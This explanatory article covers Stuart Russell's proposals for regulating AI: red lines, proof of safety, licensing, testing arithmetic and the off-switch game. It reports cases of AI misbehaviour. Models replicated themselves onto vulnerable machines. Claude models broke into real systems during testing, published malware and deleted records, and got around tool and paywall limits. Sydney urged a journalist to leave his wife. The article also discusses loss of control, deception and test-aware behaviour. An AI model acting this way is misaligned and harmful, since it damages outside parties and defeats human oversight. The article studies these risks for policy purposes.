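# Stuart Russell's proposals for regulating AI: red lines, proof of safety and licensing

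## Russell's argument for regulating AI before release

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent advocate of legal limits on artificial intelligence (AI). He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) ranks it among the most authoritative on the subject. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group at Berkeley, and he is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. His main proposal is that developers should have to show a regulator that an AI system is safe before they release it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. He made this case to the United States Senate in July and December 2023.

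The proposal mainly covers general-purpose systems. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. They then train it to act more like a conversation partner, using sample dialogues written by paid workers. Other workers rank its answers so that it learns which kinds people prefer. ChatGPT runs on models of this type. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant respect, and several companies are openly trying to build it.

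### The diagnosis

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) wrote that for most of its history, AI was fairly ordinary engineering. People designed components, understood each one, and could usually predict what a change would do. That changed with deep learning, the training of very large neural networks through quintillions of small adjustments. The resulting networks work well, but nobody can tell why they give the answers they do, even by looking at every number inside them.

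Russell supports this argument with examples of unexpected failures. An attacker can make a standard image recognition system label a picture as almost anything by altering a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice. His own group helped to show that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by adopting an unusual but legal style of play. Superhuman results in one set of conditions may therefore not carry over to another. This is a problem for regulators because they can do little with an opaque system except test it.

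Russell thinks developers do not know what goals their systems are pursuing, which makes the systems' opacity more worrying. People write for a purpose, such as selling a product or winning an election, and a network that learns to reproduce their words may also learn their purposes, as "modes" that a conversation can switch on. As an example, he pointed to a February 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney produced pages of text declaring its love for Roose and urging him to leave his wife. Russell does not object to a machine pursuing human goals on a person's behalf, only to a machine pursuing them on its own, and nobody can tell by inspecting a network which goals it has absorbed.

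This part of the diagnosis was a hypothesis in 2023, and Russell presented it as one in his testimony. The Sydney episode also fits a more ordinary explanation, that the model was continuing a melodramatic dialogue in the style of many others in its training text. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a regulator once the system can send email and spend money.

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would surpass human abilities and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In response, Russell asks how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. The failure he regards as most obvious is the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers specified badly. A capable enough system could pre-empt human interference, acquire resources and deceive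 people to achieve that objective. It would not need a robot body, since software can already buy goods online, including made-to-order DNA, and hire people for physical tasks. The outcome, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is usually called loss of control.

Parts of Russell's 2023 account are out of date. He told the senators that LLMs had no memory beyond the text in front of them, could not deliberate for long before answering, had trouble with complex plans and could not reliably add large numbers. None of this is true of the frontier models of late 2026. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic that the length of tasks its models reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Russell had cited the old weaknesses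 as reasons to think that AGI still needed several breakthroughs, while warning against complacency, so their disappearance makes his case more urgent.

The diagnosis has also changed, because imitation is now only one stage of training. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, summarises a podcast from July 2026 in which Russell traces the rise of reasoning models. Developers train these models with "verified rewards", which are given for results that can be checked, and the models pursue an objective relentlessly. The worry has therefore moved partly back from goals absorbed by imitating humans to the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues a badly specified objective. Gardels also reports that an OpenAI model had just hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and concludes that AI has crossed the threshold Russell fears. Russell is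 more careful in the passages Gardels quotes. He describes an earlier point, at which the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem, and says that most people he talks to think it has passed. This is the opinion of experts he knows, and nobody can measure either length of time.

### The race among companies

Russell argues that AI companies cannot slow down one at a time, even if the people who run them share his worry. In an interview at an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said he believed the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but that investors would fire any who did it unilaterally (NDTV, *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, 2026). He said some had told him this privately and others had said it in public. In a second interview that month, he named Dario Amodei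 of Anthropic as the only one to have said it publicly (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, 2026). He also said another chief executive had told him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate.

Nobody outside those conversations can check what was said, but public statements since then have been more in line with Russell's account. By July he was saying that both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were willing to stop if everyone else did. In September, Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026) reported that several executives had endorsed slowing development for safety reasons. These statements warrant some caution, because an executive risks little by endorsing a halt that depends on every rival agreeing to it.

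Russell calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which people pursuing their separate interests reach a result that none of them wants. A company that pauses alone loses its investors and its market, and the danger remains because its rivals carry on. If the rivals pause instead, the company that carries on wins. So each carries on, even if all of them would prefer a general stop. Russell estimated that the prize, using AGI to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, would be worth about $14 quadrillion, far more than the $600 billion-plus that, according to Bove, analysts expect American companies to invest in AI in 2026.

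By this argument, voluntary promises will not hold. Russell noted that in July 2023 major AI companies committed only to "give significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behaviour. A law that binds every company keeps careful ones from being put at a disadvantage. But a law in one country does not remove competition between countries, which is why Russell also wants an international coordinating body.

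### The burden of proof

Russell wants governments to require AI providers to show that their products meet set criteria before anyone may sell them. The same rule already applies to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. In his testimony, he responds to the objection that AI developers may be unable to meet this requirement by saying, "If that's not possible, so be it."

In a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024), in *AI*, agreed that nobody can make high-confidence statements about the safety of an LLM, but argued that the companies caused this problem by choosing that technology. Opponents complain that a law requiring such statements would shut the industry down and give China the lead. Russell compared the companies to an aviation industry that gave up on machines and bred ever larger birds. When the breeders ask for permission to carry passengers, the regulator points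 out that the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and asks for proof that they are safe. The breeders then lobby Congress to get rid of the regulations.

The parable works because everyone knows that aeroplanes were possible. It is an open question whether AI has an equivalent, a different technology with the same benefits and a safety record that engineers can vouch for. If it has none, or none for decades, Russell's rule would keep new frontier models off the market for as long as their safety cannot be shown, and the public would go without the better medicine and faster science that he expects from AI. He accepts that loss, but many of his opponents do not. Much of the dispute is over who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. Rules that apply after harm (*ex post*) leave a doubtful system on sale until someone shows that it has done damage, while rules that apply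 before release (*ex ante*) keep it off the market until the doubt is resolved. The argument for *ex ante* rules is strongest where the damage is irreversible, as in a real loss of control, because a court could not fine the company afterwards.

Russell thinks AI can be designed to be safe. He considers the common phrase "making AI safe" misleading because it treats safety as something to add after the AI exists, as if an alien spaceship had landed and people had to make its contents harmless. His alternative is in the title of a late 2023 episode of the London Futurists podcast, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. Engineers would build systems from parts that they understand, so that safety follows from the design. Having human workers rank a system's answers does not meet this standard, because it adjusts a network whose workings remain unknown. Russell compared such methods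 to nuclear plants that leak all the time and often explode.

His own candidate is the assistance game, a mathematical problem in which a machine must serve a person's interests without knowing for certain what they are. A machine that is unsure what people want has reason to defer to them and to leave alone whatever it is unsure about. It also has reason to accept being switched off, since a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome. Russell said in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, researchers can prove that people will be happy with the result. They had an assistance-game system working in the video game Minecraft, but he said it was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. A regulator who insisted on safe-by-design AI at that point would have had nothing to approve. Russell overstated the contrast when he said that such systems would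 need no testing, since in the same talk he suggested a violation detector and an off switch as a backup.

### From the principle to a program

Russell concedes that the criteria AI systems should have to meet before release are hard to define. He told the Senate in July 2023 that nobody knows how to write a test that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival, or how to define the earlier systems that might lead to them. Regulators also can't require an approved design, as they can with standard nuclear reactors, because no AI design has reasonably assured safety. Simply requiring systems to be "safe" doesn't solve the problem, since the word's meaning varies with context and culture. In January 2026 he told the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026) that systems this general have countless uses and correspondingly many ways to do harm, which makes it almost impossible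 to write rules that cover the harms.

Russell's program is a way to regulate AI without a definition of safety. In place of one, it uses behavioural red lines, which are a few clearly defined actions that a system must never take, even if a person asks it to, such as copying itself without permission. Proof of safety requires the developer to show before release, to a high stated confidence, that the system will not cross those lines. Licensing, which Russell would pair with a new federal agency, requires developers to get a regulator's permission before building or releasing certain systems. This lets the regulator hold a product back, which it could not do if it only had the power to punish.

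Russell acknowledges that meeting the red lines is necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a system could respect all of them and still do great harm in other ways. He expects the larger benefit to be indirect. To prove that its model will never copy itself, a company must first learn to predict and control the model, and that knowledge should help with dangers no one has listed. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about how companies would respond, and they might look for the narrowest fix that satisfies each rule.

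Russell's demand for proof became prominent only gradually. The July 2023 testimony stated the general principle, but its specific rule on unacceptable behaviour applied after a system had misbehaved. The system would be removed from the market immediately, and its provider might be fined. In September, Fortune (2023) described Russell's proposals as a series of red lines that governments around the world would set. In December, Russell (2023) told the Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that regulators could "at minimum require proofs" that systems will not behave in certain obviously unacceptable ways. He still called for the immediate removal from the market of any system that did.

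## Behavioural red lines and the 2025 Global Call

Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, reported that Russell argued for red lines at a finance conference in Hong Kong. He said that even without a definition of safety, people can write down a few things they definitely do not want a system to do. Two months later, Russell and eight co-authors developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025).

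### What makes a red line

A behavioural red line restricts the AI system itself, whereas a use red line restricts what people do with AI, such as the EU's limits on AI-based video surveillance. Russell and his co-authors give the example that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, must not spy on people through their webcams, even if that would help with a legitimate request. A rule aimed at users would not cover this case, because the person who made the request has done nothing wrong.

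Governments usually enforce red lines on use by punishing people who cross them. They can also enforce behavioural red lines before a product's release, through requirements on its design. Some acts could fall under either heading. The World Economic Forum article treats impersonating a human as a behaviour, while the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition that Russell signed later in 2025, lists it as a use. The classification affects whether responsibility falls on the fraudster who runs an AI caller that poses as a human or on the company whose system did not disclose that it was a machine.

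Russell and his co-authors want red lines to have three properties. Clarity means that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation would do severe harm and clearly breach social norms. Universality means that the line applies the same way across contexts, places and times.

They also require that a rule be difficult to comply with, a condition lawmakers do not usually look for. A simple output filter should not be enough, so that developers have to use system-wide monitoring, rigorous testing and better safety engineering. This gives Russell's opponents an argument, because a rule chosen partly for its difficulty looks like a way to slow the industry down. His best defence is that the behaviour is bad enough to ban anyway.

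In 2023 Russell's examples of unacceptable behaviour were self-replication, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and leaking secrets. The World Economic Forum article lists nine candidate red lines: an AI system must not copy itself, break into computer systems, advise on weapons of mass destruction, physically attack people, impersonate a human, defame real people, conduct unauthorised surveillance, disseminate private information or discriminate. The article stresses that listing a line does not mean advocating that it become law or claiming that any system has crossed it.

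They also admit that some candidate red lines lack the properties they require. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, and countries disagree about which groups discrimination law should protect. Other candidates have exceptions. The ban on physical attacks might not apply to authorised military systems, and the bans on surveillance and disclosure depend on whether someone has given permission, which leaves open who is entitled to give it.

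Even nine red lines would leave out most harms. None of them would stop an AI system from putting people out of work or making lonely users dependent on it. Dependence is a realistic concern, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a British survey in which a third of participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Russell offered the list only as a necessary minimum, and regulators would need other rules for the remaining harms. They would also have to stop companies from advertising a system as "safe" just because it respects the nine prohibitions.

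### Two candidates against the criteria

The red line against self-replication is hard to apply to an ordinary case, even though it looks like the clearest on the list. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to start ten more copies of itself and divide a large job among them. Behavioural red lines cover even acts that a person has requested, so the agent seems to have crossed this one. But the World Economic Forum article forbids systems to copy themselves "autonomously", which suggests that they may do so on instruction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counts only copying that nobody has explicitly prompted. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* refers to replication "without explicit human authorization". The agent has not crossed the line under either of these last two wordings.

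That result is sensible, but permission alone is too weak a test. A criminal might download an open-weight model, whose trained numbers (its weights) anyone can copy, and explicitly authorise it to spread across other people's computers. A workable rule would require permission from someone entitled to give it, such as the owner of each computer that receives a copy. That rule would still allow the company's agent but not the criminal's.

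The rule would also have to define a copy. Ten sessions of a model on its developer's servers may all run from one stored set of weights, in which case the weights have not moved. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, proposed a measurable definition that a regulator could use. Under it, a model must create a working copy of itself that is running, and the replication must persist and occur across different computing environments.

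With those fixes, self-replication meets the other criteria well. Few people anywhere want software to install itself on their machines without their consent. Compliance would be hard because replication consists of many steps that are harmless on their own, such as copying a file or renting a server, so a filter that checks one output at a time could easily miss it.

Advice on weapons of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable, and international conventions already ban biological and chemical weapons, but a red line against such advice is hard to define clearly. Russell and his co-authors concede that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An explanation that tells a virologist nothing new may give a novice the knowledge they lacked. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing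 a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. A student on a legitimate project would benefit from the same help. A rule based on the user's purpose would force developers to guess that purpose, while a rule based on the topic would ban a good deal of ordinary biology.

Specialists may be able to narrow the gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of possible misuses of AI in a March 2026 report, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. But a public list detailed enough to test a model against might also help the people it is meant to stop, so part of the definition would probably have to stay secret.

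### Whether models can replicate

Most of the evidence on self-replication concerns ability. Researchers tell a model to replicate, usually in simplified conditions, and count how often it succeeds. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported success rates as high as 70% for two models. On 11 simplified tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The Institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

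By 2026 models could manage the later stages too, at least against weak defences. Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, told models to break into computers that had deliberately planted security flaws and start a working copy of a model there. Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family each reached 33%. In one run, the Qwen model spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the success rate a year earlier as 6%.

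However, only the Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of Claude and GPT, so the researchers had those models install Qwen instead. A ban on systems copying *themselves* would therefore not cover the most successful model in the study. The machines were also easy targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

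Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. A model that spread across these devices would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off, although the number of copies might take days to double. In the two Anthropic researchers' simplified tests, GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Models small enough to run on such devices could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

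Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication at all, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The dispute is partly about what "self-replication" means, and a regulator would have to settle it before enforcing a ban.

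These experiments measured what models can do when instructed, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would replicate against its operators' wishes. They make the danger more concrete and expose a problem with the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which would prohibit developing systems *capable* of replicating without authorisation. Read literally, that could cover models already available. The World Economic Forum version forbids only the act of replicating without authorisation.

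### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident to the original three. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, in which the models were to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

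Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns.

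Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased, since the models had considerable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do real harm and still carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The episode supports Russell's choice to regulate actions, because the break-in was not in doubt, while even a developer with full access to its own model had trouble establishing what the model "believed".

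In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation, but it considers such actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended behaviour in a wider range of work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-access tool. Some of the websites belonged to American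 federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The October cases are a useful test of the ban on breaking into computers. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw is a break-in by any ordinary standard. Getting data without paying the fee might be a break-in or only a breach of the website's terms, and when Claude evades the limits of its own tool, it does not necessarily access anyone else's computer. A narrow definition of a break-in would not cover most of this behaviour, while a wide one would treat fairly minor misconduct as a violation that, under Russell's proposal, takes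 a product off the market.

### The Global Call

An international group of scientists had proposed red lines before the World Economic Forum article appeared. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, issued the Beijing statement. It called for several red lines, including a restriction on systems that can replicate or evolve without human oversight. At a summit in Seoul the same year, leading AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for when severe risks would become intolerable.

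The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, urges governments to choose clear and verifiable red lines and reach an international agreement on them, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that meaningful control will become harder to exert. Two nonprofit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Russell's research centre at Berkeley, was also an organiser.

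By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations supported the Call. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, signed as an organisation. Signing the Call does not commit anyone to a particular red line, so Z.ai broke no promise by developing a model that can replicate itself in tests.

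The organisers suggest examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The suggested red lines on how people use AI include giving it authority over nuclear launches, deploying lethal weapons without meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. The suggested red lines on how AI systems behave cover uncontrolled cyberattack agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down. Leaving the definitions open made it easier to gather signatures from people who disagree about details. It also made the signatures much weaker evidence of support for any particular red line than for having red lines at all.

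The Call's opening warns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but none of the example red lines mentions it. Someone who fears loss of control above all could object that the list omits the most important item. The organisers' general answer is that the campaign endorses no specific red lines and chose examples that could command broad international consensus. Two of the examples would address the danger indirectly by prohibiting systems that can significantly improve themselves without authorisation and systems that people cannot shut down. A superintelligent system that complied with both prohibitions would remain legal, which people who want to ban superintelligence outright are unlikely to accept.

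### What governments have agreed

The organisers proposed that states endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Treaty negotiations could then begin by the end of the year, through a United Nations resolution or a joint statement by willing governments. The organisers' account of progress up to July describes workshops and expressions of support, but no endorsement by states at the summit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers one workshop, at which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed how to define and enforce red lines. According to the organisers, the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities, came up at every workshop. This consistency is encouraging, though people who attend workshops on red lines are likely to support them.

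By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a set of behavioural red lines. The older agreements that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites as precedents mostly concern how AI is used. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that does not regulate the technology itself.

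The United States and China have since moved closer on general principles. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks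 mentioned this agreement.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These commitments are broad, and "human control" has much the same weakness as "safe", because a regulator cannot test for it until someone defines it. Britain plans to pursue the Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027, after the Call's deadline.

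## Proof of safety and the comparison with nuclear power and aviation

Once a regulator has set a red line, it has to decide how much evidence to require that a system will not cross it. Russell uses the word "proof" for a wide range of evidence. In his 2024 talk to safety researchers, he gave medicines as one model for the proof he wants, and drug companies provide statistical evidence from clinical trials. In the same talk, he said that AI systems more capable than people would need formal mathematical guarantees.

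The least demanding version is a safety case, which Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum define, following the UK Ministry of Defence, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case for a coding agent might include the claims that the agent runs in a sealed environment, that a monitor blocks suspicious commands, and that skilled testers failed to make it break out. A regulator could examine each claim and reject the case if any was weak.

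The most demanding version is a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a computer can check line by line. Russell and his co-authors call it the "gold standard" for software but accept other approaches. A correct formal proof leaves no chance of failure as long as its assumptions hold. Because those assumptions may not hold, Russell and his co-authors also want built-in safeguards that stop a violation if the safety case turns out to be wrong.

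### What regulators require of reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The Commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals proposed a stricter guideline of one in a million a year for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity. Russell put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year in a Munich talk in January 2026, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*, but at one in ten million in the 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Both figures are much stricter than the American benchmark for core damage.

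The industry's record is worse than any of these numbers. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima add up to five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Engineers calculate the risk for a particular design, and the calculation can miss a shared cause of failure, such as the tsunami that disabled three reactors at once.

Large passenger aircraft in the United States must comply with airworthiness standards called Part 25 (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026). Under the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. This probability target applies to each type of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

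The standard American endurance test for a new engine lasts 150 hours, far short of the billion hours of flight it would take to check this directly. Analysis supplies most of the remaining evidence. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can multiply the two probabilities because they know how the parts wear out and can show that one failure does not cause the other.

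This method does not work well for software, which does not wear out and fails only when some input exposes a mistake in the design. Aviation regulators therefore require a disciplined development process for software instead of a failure probability, and the process becomes stricter as the consequences of an error become more serious. Formal proof has a limited role, and nobody has formally proved a whole aircraft safe. In 2003 a program called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of certain programming errors, such as division by zero.

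Certification can also fail when its assumptions about people are wrong. Boeing assumed in its analysis of the 737 MAX that pilots would quickly counteract a fault in a new automatic control function. They did not, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The comparison with nuclear power and aviation supports Russell's demand that the maker produce evidence before release and meet a stated level of risk. It gives less support to a demand for formal proof, which neither industry requires for a whole product. Russell could reply that these industries can do without formal proof because they understand their machines. An AI developer can't estimate a neural network's risk by multiplying the failure rates of its parts, because nobody knows what most of the parts do. An AI agent pursuing a goal may also look for ways around its restrictions, a risk that reactors don't pose.

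### A tolerance of one in 100 million

Russell thinks the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. By contrast, he says some company leaders estimate the risk at one in ten or one in five, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his September reply to Dario Amodei in the Guardian. In Munich, he compared the acceptable risk to the risk from an asteroid and said the companies were "off by a factor of 10m", The New World reported.

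That factor is correct only if the leaders' estimates are yearly, and they do not appear to be. In another interview in January 2026, Russell described them as the chance of human extinction if the companies achieve their goal of building AGI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate for a specific period. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, which is roughly a million times Russell's limit instead of ten million.

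Russell's argument still holds after the correction, since a millionfold gap is enormous. A bigger weakness is that the AI risk estimates, including the 10% figure, are personal judgements, whereas a reactor's risk figure comes from an analysis of its design that other engineers can check.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each AI system or to all of them together. If a million systems shared a yearly limit of one in 100 million equally, each system's limit would be one in 100 trillion. The limit also doesn't have to be the same for every red line. NDTV quoted Russell asking governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", so a regulator could tolerate more risk of defamation than of uncontrolled replication.

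### The arithmetic of testing

If a system crosses a red line at a constant rate of *p* per year, and each year of testing is independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* system-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*pn*). To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less. This happens when *pn* reaches about 3, so the test must run for about 3/*p* system-years without a violation.

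Demonstrating a rate of one in 100 million a year would require 300 million system-years without a violation. A million copies running continuously would take 300 years to reach that total. If one violation occurred, the requirement would rise to about 475 million system-years. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

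Testing is much more practical for looser limits. A regulator that accepted a rate of one in 1,000 a year could ask for 3,000 system-years of testing, which 3,000 copies of the system would complete in one year. Testing could therefore provide much of the evidence that a system complies with the less severe red lines.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that favor the tester. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million copies given similar tasks provide much less information than a million independent systems would. The rate will not stay constant if attackers discover a new trick after release. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Because of these problems, Russell wants the guarantee to come from the system's design.

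### Machines that check proofs

Even a perfect method of building safe AI would not stop someone from running an unsafe system. To prevent this, Russell proposes proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It lets a computer run a stranger's program without having to trust its author.

The owner of the computer publishes a precise safety rule, for example that a program may read only certain parts of the memory. The producer writes a program, works out a logical statement that must be true if the program obeys the rule, proves it, and sends the program with the proof attached. The receiving computer derives the logical statement again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes it. It runs the program only if the proof is valid.

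Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so the producer does most of the work. The method also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer derives a different statement to be proved, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still holds, the altered program still obeys the rule.

Russell wants to build this check into hardware. In his July 2023 testimony, he described a switch from machines that run anything not known to be malicious to machines that run only software known to be safe. The machines could start with a simpler check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised software producer. Proofs would later remove the need for an authority to decide who may publish software. He thinks the plan is feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips, and their factories cost tens of billions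 of dollars. Software companies could speed up the change by releasing new versions of their products that run only on machines with the check.

Russell admitted that this would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Existing computers would continue to run unproved software for years, and a country outside the agreement could make chips without the check. Neural networks pose a further problem because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, which the program that runs it treats as data. That program is fairly short and does the same arithmetic whatever the model is doing, so proving that it uses memory correctly would not show that the model will refuse to help a terrorist.

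A more promising use of proof is to establish properties of the software around the model. A developer might prove that the program carrying out an agent's commands never opens a connection to an address outside an approved list, whatever the model outputs. This would rule out many break-ins without anyone having to understand the model, though the agent could still attack a computer on the list.

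### Designs that could be proved safe

The mathematical core of Russell's preferred design, the assistance game, appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with three colleagues. The paper considers a machine that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is real, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting them decide is worth 6 on average. In general, if *U* is the action's unknown value, letting the person decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the larger of E[*U*] and 0.

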